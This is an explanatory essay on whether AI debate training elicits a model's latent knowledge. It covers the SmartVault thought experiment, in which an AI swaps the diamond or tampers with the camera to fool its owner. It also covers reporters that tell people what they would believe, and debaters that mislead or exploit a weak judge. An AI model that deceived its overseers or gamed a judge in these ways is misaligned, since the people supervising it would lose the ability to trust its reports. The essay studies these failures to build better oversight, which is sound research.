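# Does AI debate draw out what a model knows or only what convinces the judge?

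## Debate and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two models argue in front of a judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one, and training rewards the model that the judge declares the winner. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the open AI safety problem of training a model to report what it has worked out about a situation when the people asking cannot check the report. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not state. Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2018 paper that introduced debate and the 2021 report that set out ELK.

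Debate and eliciting latent knowledge both start from a limit on human feedback. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what a person can contribute to the training. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can judge others but not easily demonstrate them, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In still harder tasks, the supervisor cannot tell a good result from a bad one, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which refines the rules of debate, gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly.

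### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

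The judge follows plain-language instructions, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward depends only on the judge's verdict. Nobody has an answer key for the questions debate is meant to handle, so the truth affects training only by influencing the judge.

After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the answer that a debater gives at step 2. During training, they can save human time by training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. The two debaters can be copies of one network playing against itself, as in the training of the strongest Go programs, which keeps them evenly matched and gives them the same learned knowledge.

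The paper illustrates the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more might well side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and gives up. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may have felt certain about Bali before Alice mentioned the passport.

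The debaters follow a single line through a large tree of possible arguments rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. Alice would lose if she dropped Alaska halfway and switched to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues argue that, if both sides play well, this one line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches a single game between two Go professionals learns something about which is stronger, without being able to evaluate the moves.

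The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. If it does, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, Irving and Amodei concede that no theory guarantees that training will reach this equilibrium. They also note that debaters use more computation than models that learn to answer directly. That could matter a good deal in practice, because developers may pass over a safe method for one that needs less computation. Researchers in this field call a safety method "competitive" if it needs little more computation than training the same model without it.

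### Choosing a side and being given one

Debaters in the 2018 proposal choose what to argue, whereas each side in a courtroom starts with a position to defend. Both debaters may argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues saw this freedom as a safety feature because no debater is assigned to fool the judge and the developers do not explicitly train any model to deceive.

Experimenters have mostly assigned the sides instead, beginning with Irving and colleagues. In their test on images of handwritten digits, one debater always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They reasoned that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose would learn it. The training plan in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a recorded talk, also assigns each debater a side and rewards the debater according to the judge's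 confidence in that side's answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call these set-ups "assigned-role" and add an intermediate form, open debate, in which one debater takes the answer it prefers and the other automatically gets the opposite. The experimenters inferred this preference from debates they had already run, by picking out the debater whose assigned answer matched what the same model said under direct questioning. They left to future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may agree.

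Assigning sides also makes it harder to tell whether a debater is lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, in which case it is not lying and may argue as well as its opponent. They therefore measured beliefs before the debates by asking a model each question five times and taking its most frequent answer as its position. They discarded questions on which rewording produced inconsistent answers. Experiments with assigned sides can measure how often the judge finds the truth, but they give only indirect evidence of what a debater would say if left to choose, which is what someone trying to elicit its latent knowledge needs to know.

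### The SmartVault

To explain the problem, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

The predictor at the core of that system takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecast rates highly. Some of the resulting plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are not. A plan that people can't follow might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so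 that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The forecast video looks excellent in both cases, so the ratings don't steer the search away from such plans.

More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position. They propose instead to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, so it has the information needed to answer.

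The reporter is an additional output attached to the predictor that answers questions in ordinary language. It shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough for a person to notice. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. The developers then hope that it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow events.

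### Two reporters with the same score

To see how this hope might fail, suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. Once some of the values are known, the rules of probability give the likely values of the others. The predictor starts with the first part of the video and the actions, and infers everything else, including the rest of the video. Its variables might be as low-level as the voltage on a wire or as high-level as the presence of the diamond. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with its own variables, whose values they infer after seeing the entire video and the actions.

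Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier than this. They use the Bayes net as a test case, reasoning that a method meant to work on any predictor should work on such a simple one.

Training on the easy cases could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the values the predictor inferred into the values a human should assign to the variables in the human net, then reads the answer from them. The human simulator discards nearly everything the predictor inferred. It uses only the video and the actions to work out how a person who saw them would fill in the human net, and gives that person's answer.

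| What happens in the vault | What a person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief visibly knocks the camera aside and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| An intricate plan removes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture | Still there | Gone | Still there |

The training set can contain only situations like those in the top two rows, because people know the right answer only in those. The two reporters behave identically there, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Nothing in the data favours the direct translator, and any mistake by the labellers favours the human simulator, which copies it. But the owner most needs a truthful reporter in situations like the one in the bottom row.

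The two are also hard to tell apart by outward signs. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its ELK report, *ELK prize results*, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A variant of the human simulator can pass that test. It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video.

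### Ontology

The direct translator depends on a correspondence between two sets of variables. In this literature, an "ontology" is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. In the test case, it is the list of variables in the Bayes net. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the ELK report, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

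Christiano and colleagues give a case in which the mapping is easy. The human net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, and each variable's value is whatever occupies that position. To translate, the reporter searches the positions for the diamond and sets the human variable to the option that includes those coordinates.

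This works because "diamond" is one of the things the predictor records at a position. In an ontology mismatch, the model lacks the concepts that people use. A person might think in terms of solid objects where the model has only atoms. A model might also forecast the course of a society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or prefers. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, where the quantities inside the model resemble no human concept. A correct translation may exist even then, but it could be long and hard to learn. The human simulator avoids this difficulty because it needs the video, the actions and a model of human reasoning, none of which becomes more complicated as the predictor's ontology grows stranger.

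### Only unambiguous questions

Some questions have no clear answer across a gap of this kind, and Christiano and colleagues set those aside. They work on what they call the "narrow" version of ELK, which a reporter fails only if it gives a plainly wrong answer to a straightforward question about the world when the model understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. They have no formal definition of "knows", but one of the informal signs they look for is a feature of the model's computation that improves the model's predictions by tracking the fact in question.

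Research on eliciting latent knowledge uses the example of a chair to show which questions an AI should answer correctly. Someone asks an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though the fields have changed. If somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it is wrong to say that the same chair has been there all along. If somebody replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, whether it is still the "same" chair is debatable, and the research does not depend on the AI's answer. It would still be false to say that nothing happened to the chair.

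The restriction also means that a reporter does not have to teach people new concepts. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for safety, because people who can find out whether they are safe or only look safe on camera can leave the harder questions for later.

### From reporters to debaters

A debater learns from human verdicts much as a reporter learns from human labels, so the same ambiguity can arise in both. A debater might win through the honest strategy of arguing for the true answer with true statements. This corresponds to the direct translator if the debater draws those statements from its own understanding of the situation. It might also win by predicting what the judge will believe after the arguments and saying that, as a human simulator would. When the judge ends up believing the truth, the verdict rewards both strategies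 equally.

Training a reporter, however, involves no opponent. In a debate about the vault, Alice may say that the diamond is safe, but Bob also knows about the tampering and could win by exposing it. The judge hears his objection before deciding, whereas the people labelling videos saw only the video and the actions. Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate solves ELK even if it otherwise works, but many researchers are still developing it to supervise models that know more than their judges. Does training by debate favour the direct translator or the human simulator, and does having an opponent change the answer? What happens when the debaters' knowledge doesn't map easily onto the judge's concepts?

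## The view that debate rewards whatever convinces the judge

On one view, debate training strengthens whatever behaviour persuades the judge, because the judge's verdict sets the reward. A model trained this way learns to predict how the judge will decide, and it reveals what it knows about the world only when that helps it win.

A candid debater always argues for the answer it believes, while a strategic debater with the same knowledge argues for the answer it expects to win with. If the strategic debater predicts the judge accurately, the two behave identically and earn the same reward on questions where the truth wins, and the strategic debater earns more on all the others. Even a few questions where the truth loses are therefore enough for training to favour the strategic debater. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator in ELK for the same reason.

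Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, express the incentive as a formula. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters can see the whole list. They announce their answers, a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing facts to the judge, up to N facts each. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly after each fact, and ends with an estimate b. The first debater's payoff is

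u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and its opponent's payoff is the negative of this. A debater gains by being closer than its opponent to the judge's final estimate. The true answer does not appear in the formula, and Kovařík and Carey use it only to measure the error afterwards. They prove that, if chance decides who argues first, a debater's best answers are exactly those within a certain range. One end of the range is the estimate the judge reaches under best play when the debater arguing for the higher number goes first, and the other end is the estimate when that debater goes second. Both debaters know the truth, yet the best that either can do is to forecast the judge.

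In one of their examples, the question is whether an odd number of twenty switches are on. The judge thinks each switch is as likely to be on as off, and each debater may reveal ten facts. The probability stays at one half until the judge has seen all twenty switches, and either debater can prevent that by revealing something irrelevant. The only best answer is therefore one half, which both debaters know to be wrong.

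Other questions favour one side. If the question is whether all twenty switches are on, and they are, an honest debater can show only ten of them. Its opponent reveals nothing useful, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. The true answer wins in this model when it depends on no more than N facts, because either debater can then reveal them all.

Irving and colleagues accept that debate rewards whatever convinces the judge. They concede that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. But they think the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, would be worse, because the debaters could settle on lies that are consistent with each other, and nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against. They hope instead that the most convincing play will be to find arguments that the other side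 missed.

Experiments give some support to both this worry and the hope that debate draws out what a model knows. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker judge. When they set no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate training eventually leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When critiques were capped at 150 words or fewer, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports more accurate verdicts after training debaters to win.

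### What a debater models, what it says and what the judge concludes

The complaint that a debater tells the judge whatever the judge will believe could mean that the debater contains a model of the judge, that its statements don't match its own representation of the world, or that the judge reaches a false verdict. Any of these can be true without the others.

A debater can model the judge in detail without saying anything false. In the holiday debate, Alice needs some idea of how the traveller thinks to see that the late passport will matter more than the quality of the beaches. A good teacher also considers how students think when choosing an example. A debater could also exploit the judge without modelling anyone. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, the critic could have won just by habitually writing at length.

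It would also be hard to tell whether a debater contains such a model. One possible test is to check whether the debater's internal computation helps predict human answers. The Alignment Research Center considered similar proposals for ELK reporters and found a counterexample. Training might produce a human simulator so scrambled that unscrambling it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. The test would then give the same result for this reporter as for a direct translator.

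True statements do not guarantee a true verdict either. Kovařík and Carey's model assumes that debaters never lie, because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could test it and penalise the liar. The judge can still end up badly wrong, as with the twenty switches, because each debater chooses which truths to reveal.

The same thing happened in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters revealed single pixels of an image and could not lie about them. With six pixels revealed in total, the debater arguing for the wrong digit still won on about 11% of the images. Passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8 was especially easy. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater might see a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, which would prove that the digit was not an 8, but the rule prevented it from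 showing that spot to the judge.

A judge can also reach the right verdict because of statements that the winning debater internally represents as false. For example, a debater might defend the right answer with a bad argument because the judge will follow it more easily than the good one. This may not matter to someone who wants only the answer, but someone who wants to find out what the model knows would be misled about the reasons for that answer.

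When experimenters assign the sides, a debater's statements are weak evidence of its beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the instructions give each debater a statement to defend, call winning "the primary objective" and forbid conceding. A debater that knows its assigned statement is false cannot both follow these instructions and report what it believes, so if it argues for the false statement, that shows only that it followed the instructions.

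That leaves the verdict and the answer a debater picks when it is free to choose. Even with a free choice, a debater may not pick the answer it believes. If it expects to lose with that answer, it has a reason to pick another. When Carro and colleagues let models choose sides on questions of opinion, the models tended to prefer the side that suited the judge they had been told about. The reward draws out what a model knows only when the true answer is also the one that wins the debate.

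### Belief before and after the arguments

Like ELK's human simulator, a debater predicts what the judge will believe, but it predicts the judge's belief after hearing the best arguments from both sides. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, the human simulator reports the judge's estimate before anyone has revealed a fact, whereas a debater does best by forecasting the estimate after each side has revealed N facts.

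Christiano and colleagues consider stronger simulators that come closer to this. In one of their training strategies, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, and training penalises it. Training could still produce a reporter that works out what a person would conclude after checking all hundred vulnerabilities, and its answers would match the operator's labels.

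They then suppose that AI assistants, perhaps themselves trained by debate, teach the operator new science, so that the operator can carry out and label tampering that no untaught person would understand. A simulator can again match these labels by giving the answer that people would reach with the best understanding the assistants could give them using the available computation. It fails only on tampering that even those people would not understand, such as an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through some property of transistors that nobody has taught them about.

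A debater that aims at the judge's final belief is closer to this well-taught simulator than to the original one. If its opponent can explain vulnerability 9, denying the tampering loses the debate, so debate removes many of the errors that make the simple human simulator dangerous. The transistor attack remains a problem unless a debater can explain it to the judge before the debate ends.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because they see no general reason to expect debate to draw out what a predictor knows. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, and this may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than human science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also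 explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might take far more compute to train.

The judge's final belief also depends on the rules of the debate, including its length and who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey derive from this a warning sign that developers can check without knowing the right answer. If reversing the order of speakers changes the outcome a great deal, the debate is probably far from the truth. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the judge's estimates under the two orders. A small gap, however, is little evidence that the debate is accurate. In the question about an odd or even number of switches, the judge ends at one half whoever speaks first, so the gap is zero, but the error is as large as one half.

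### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A judge has watched the SmartVault's video and gives a probability of 0.95 that the diamond is present. In fact a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera, and both debaters know this. One debater answers "present" and the other answers "gone". Each debater's reward is the judge's final probability for its answer, so the two rewards add up to 1. To keep the sums simple, assume that the diamond is gone if and only if somebody tampered with the camera.

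The judge updates by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 0.95 that the diamond is present means odds of 19 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely the evidence is if somebody tampered with the camera than if nobody did. The judge divides the odds that the diamond is present by this ratio.

Suppose the debater arguing "gone" points out that the random noise in the picture repeats exactly every ten minutes, as it would in a looped recording. The judge can confirm this by comparing frames. If such repetition is 361 times as likely when somebody has tampered with the camera, the odds change from 19:1 to 19:361, or 1:19, and the judge now gives "gone" a probability of 0.95. The table compares this case with two in which the debaters know just as much but can show the judge less.

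| Case | What the debater arguing "gone" can do | Likelihood ratio | Final odds, present to gone | Reward for "gone" | Reward for "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Show evidence of tampering that the judge can check | 361 | 1:19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (b) | Say that somebody tampered with the camera, with nothing for the judge to check | 1 | 19:1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| (c) | Find no way to express the tampering in human terms | 1 | 19:1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

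In case (b), a debater assigned to argue "gone" would make the accusation whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from it. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that two debaters can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The judge might be able to treat the accusation as weak evidence for a while, if debaters made it more often when it was true. But if unsupported accusations influenced the judge, debaters would also be rewarded for making them when nobody had touched the camera. Training would then encourage the accusation in both situations, and the likelihood ratio would fall back towards 1.

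In case (c), the debater may have an accurate representation of what happened to the transistors, but nothing it could say would convey this to the judge. Anything it said would sound the same as a story made up by a debater whose diamond was safe.

The reward favours the true answer only in case (a). The debaters know about the theft in all three cases, and the judge never reasons badly. Given only the video, 0.95 may be a sensible probability. A biased judge would create more ways for the true answer to lose, but the incentive to say "present" exists even without bias.

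The example also shows what debaters would do if they could choose their answers. Suppose each debater's payoff is its own reward minus its opponent's, so that the game stays zero-sum and two debaters who agree each get zero. In case (a), a debater that says "gone" against an opponent that says "present" gains 0.90, so both do best to say "gone". In cases (b) and (c), the same choice loses 0.90, so both say "present". A developer who skipped the debate and took the answer would then get "present", even though the model represents the theft.

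Evidence can also be real and checkable but too weak. "Gone" earns more than "present" only if the likelihood ratio is above 19, the judge's starting odds. A clue with a ratio of 10 leaves the odds at 19:10, and "gone" earns about 0.34. Two such clues, if independent, have a combined ratio of 100, and "gone" earns about 0.84. Kovařík and Carey analyse this kind of debate using log odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. Each debater does best by using its N strongest pieces, so the true answer can lose if many weak clues support it and a few strong ones count against it.

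When the judge only declares a winner, a debater that is behind has another reason to mislead. Irving and colleagues compare it to a losing Go player who starts a large fight, because a gamble that usually worsens the final score may still raise the chance of winning. In a debate, the gamble could be searching for a subtle true argument or telling a lie. They suggest graded scores, like the probabilities in this example, to make such gambles less attractive.

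*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on programming problems and visual puzzles, adding a critic improved a weak judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models and tasks and gave no benefit in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify. A judge that only summarised what the critic said gained nothing.

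The worked example does not show how often real questions resemble case (a), and defenders of debate have the most room to reply here. Theorems on honest play describe conditions under which a debater with the true answer can always lead the judge to a decisive point that the judge can check. If most questions that matter for safety met such conditions, a debater rewarded only for winning would usually have to tell the truth. Someone can therefore accept this view of the reward and still support debate.

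### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues propose that when a debate cannot settle a question, the judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against its opponent. A debater that knows about the tampering but cannot prove it could say that nobody can tell from the available evidence whether the picture is genuine, and challenge its opponent to propose a way to check. The owner would then get a warning instead of a false assurance. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable but warn that successful lies "could be disastrous".

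The warning would still leave out what the debaters know. If the diamond were safe and the judge couldn't confirm that the camera was working, a debater could make the same argument and win. The owner would learn that the camera can't show whether the diamond is safe, which is useful, but would get the same warning whether or not it had been stolen.

The judge must also decide how much doubt to accept. Debate is useless if a debater can always win by arguing that nothing is certain, but developers would notice a debater that claimed ignorance on every question. Irving and colleagues point out that developers might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should admit ignorance but doesn't, and its opponent cannot convince the judge that it should.

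## The view that an opponent makes honesty the winning strategy

Defenders of debate expect honesty to win because the judge also hears an opponent. In the SmartVault example, the true answer won when a debater could show the judge evidence that the judge could check. They think a capable opponent makes this the usual outcome, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and can lose if the opponent refutes any one of them.

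Irving and colleagues tried this on a website where people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Only the debaters saw the photograph, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle she has drawn is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog and can't admit that the green is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the picture. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game, though they ran no formal experiment.

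Their rules for the judge also favour the critic. A debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, no matter how many the opponent has made. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

### One line of argument and the whole tree

A short debate can represent all the arguments that the debaters could have made but didn't. In an invented example, Alice correctly claims that a lorry will fit through a tunnel. She has two possible openings, and Bob has two possible replies to each.

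| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Who convinces the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry drove through last week | It carried a lower load last week | Bob |
| The lorry drove through last week | Workers have raised the road since then | Bob |
| A surveyor measured the tunnel yesterday and found room to spare | The surveyor measured a different tunnel | Alice, because the survey names the tunnel |
| A surveyor measured the tunnel yesterday and found room to spare | The load is taller than its papers state | Alice, because a photograph shows the load beside a measuring pole |

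If Alice plays well, she opens with the survey and wins whichever reply Bob chooses. The judge hears only one row of the table, but both debaters chose from the whole table, so the result shows that Alice has an opening that wins against every reply. If the lorry were too tall and the judge decided every row correctly, Bob would have a winning reply to each opening and would choose it. Good play matters because Alice would lose, even with the true answer, if she opened with last week's journey. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, but the judge still reads only six statements.

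Irving and colleagues make the argument precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can answer questions in the class P on its own. If a single debater may give it a solution to check, it can also answer questions in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each extra turn of debate adds another layer of reply and counter-reply. When the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, debate lets the judge answer questions in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

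One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first figure is right and the second is one too high, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice must split her 11 in the same way, and Bob again points to the half where she is lying. After at most seven splits she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 57, is prime, and the judge only has to see that 57 is 3 times 19. For a range of a trillion numbers, about forty splits are enough.

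Bob can point to the right half only if he knows the true counts, and for large ranges no known method finds them quickly. The theorem assumes optimal play, which may take exponential computation. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge need not limit what debaters can establish. Real debaters have limited computation, so a liar may win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can locate.

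### Cross-examination

People who tried to debate harder questions found that dishonest debaters were good at avoiding the decisive point. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early, free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject.

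The researchers then made the debaters focus on one claim at a time, and ambiguity became the main problem. Defining a concept that the judge has never encountered is hard in 250 characters. A dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

Cross-examination is their remedy. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after it made a particular claim. The copies can't communicate with one another or see what came later. Suppose Bob uses "the density of the ice" sometimes to mean the frozen water alone and sometimes to mean the water together with the bubble. Alice asks a copy of Bob, taken when he first used the phrase, which he means. The copy can't know which meaning will be convenient three rounds later. Bob must therefore settle the meaning in advance, which lets Alice attack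 the flaw, or risk contradicting himself in front of the judge. Human debaters need teams and some pretence to do this, but with a language model the developers only have to remove the later messages and ask again.

The experiment with handwritten digits had already given some evidence that commitment makes lying harder. The liar succeeded in about 11% of games when it had to name its false digit at the start, and in about 26% when Irving and colleagues let it change its answer during the game.

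In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Roughly, a debater can commit to an argument far too long for anyone to read, and the opponent can then ask about the few parts that matter. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice too. But a debater can still tell the same lie every time, and the opponent still has to expose it.

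### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result leaves open whether an honest debater with realistic computing power can win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design protocols in which such a debater can win, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem itself, and the judge does much less.

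Their model has a procedure, M, and a human oracle, O. M is a fixed series of steps, which in practice would be plain-language instructions. O stands for human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. The parties can question O but cannot inspect how it produces its answers. M consults O at some steps, and M's final output is defined as the correct answer. A debater consults O by predicting what people would say, based on its training, while the judge gets answers from real people.

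Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Under M, the reviewer searches for studies, leaves out any with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomised trials of at least six weeks that measure exam results, and runs a particular statistical analysis. O determines whether a study has a clear flaw.

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, a short protocol would be enough. Debater A writes down the result of every step of the procedure. Debater B names one step that A got wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on, asking a person at most a fixed number of questions. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by carrying out the same procedure.

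People do disagree, however, and randomness gives a liar room. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could choose the random events in a simulation so that each step looks plausible while the outcome as a whole is wildly improbable. The fuller protocol deals with this as follows:

1. A reports the probability that the answer at the next step is yes, given the relevant earlier steps.
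2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each gets a number from an independent copy of the other, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. If either number is truly random, so is the result.
3. A records "yes" if the random number is no greater than the reported probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. B may challenge the reported probability and end the debate. If B does not, A goes on to the next step.
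5. After a challenge, the judge puts the disputed question to human raters many times. If the share who say yes differs from A's figure by more than a set margin, B wins. Otherwise A wins.
6. If B never makes a challenge, the last entry is the verdict.

In the caffeine review, A might leave out a study and report a three-quarters probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters look only at that study, and A wins if about three quarters of them find the flaw.

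Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if M would answer yes with probability of at least two thirds, an honest A wins at least three fifths of the time, whatever B does. If M would answer yes with probability of at most one third, an honest B keeps A's wins to at most two fifths. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes mistakes rarer. The proof requires that slightly different human answers not change M's outcome too much, because tiny errors at thousands of steps could otherwise add up. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount, where K is a number that measures M's sensitivity.

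The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of K, but not with the number of steps in M. For some procedures, though, K itself grows with the number of steps, which reduces or removes this advantage. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the proof give a margin of 1 in 600 and about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

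### What the verdict matches

The theorem connects the verdict with what M would output given access to human judgement, not with what a debater's own world model contains. Suppose that, for the SmartVault, M consists of showing people the video frame by frame and answering "present" if they see nothing wrong. After an attack through the transistors, people see nothing wrong, so M outputs "present". A debater that gives this answer is following the honest strategy as the theorem defines it, and one that answers "gone" loses, even though both debaters' world models represent the theft. This resembles the well-taught human simulator, which gives the answer that people would reach after a long and careful examination. Debate gets that answer without people having to carry out the whole examination.

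A variant of the protocol lets a debater use more of what it knows. Debater A first offers a "witness", a proposed solution with an argument for it, and M becomes a procedure for checking that argument. A debater that knows about the tampering could offer the repeating noise in the picture as its witness, and people following M would compare the frames. The opponent does change the outcome here, because a debater that denies the tampering can lose to one that offers the witness, and a debater that invents tampering can lose when its opponent points to the step where the invented evidence fails.

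But the witness must be something that people could verify if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorems cover computations that a person could check by reading the entire record, and that a very powerful AI might do useful computations without such a record. They also assume that debaters predict human answers very accurately on any question, and they leave open what happens when the human oracle, O, is wrong about some questions. The theorem can show that debate saves human effort, but not that the human answers are right, because it treats them as ground truth.

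### Why one debater is not enough, and how much the judge must read

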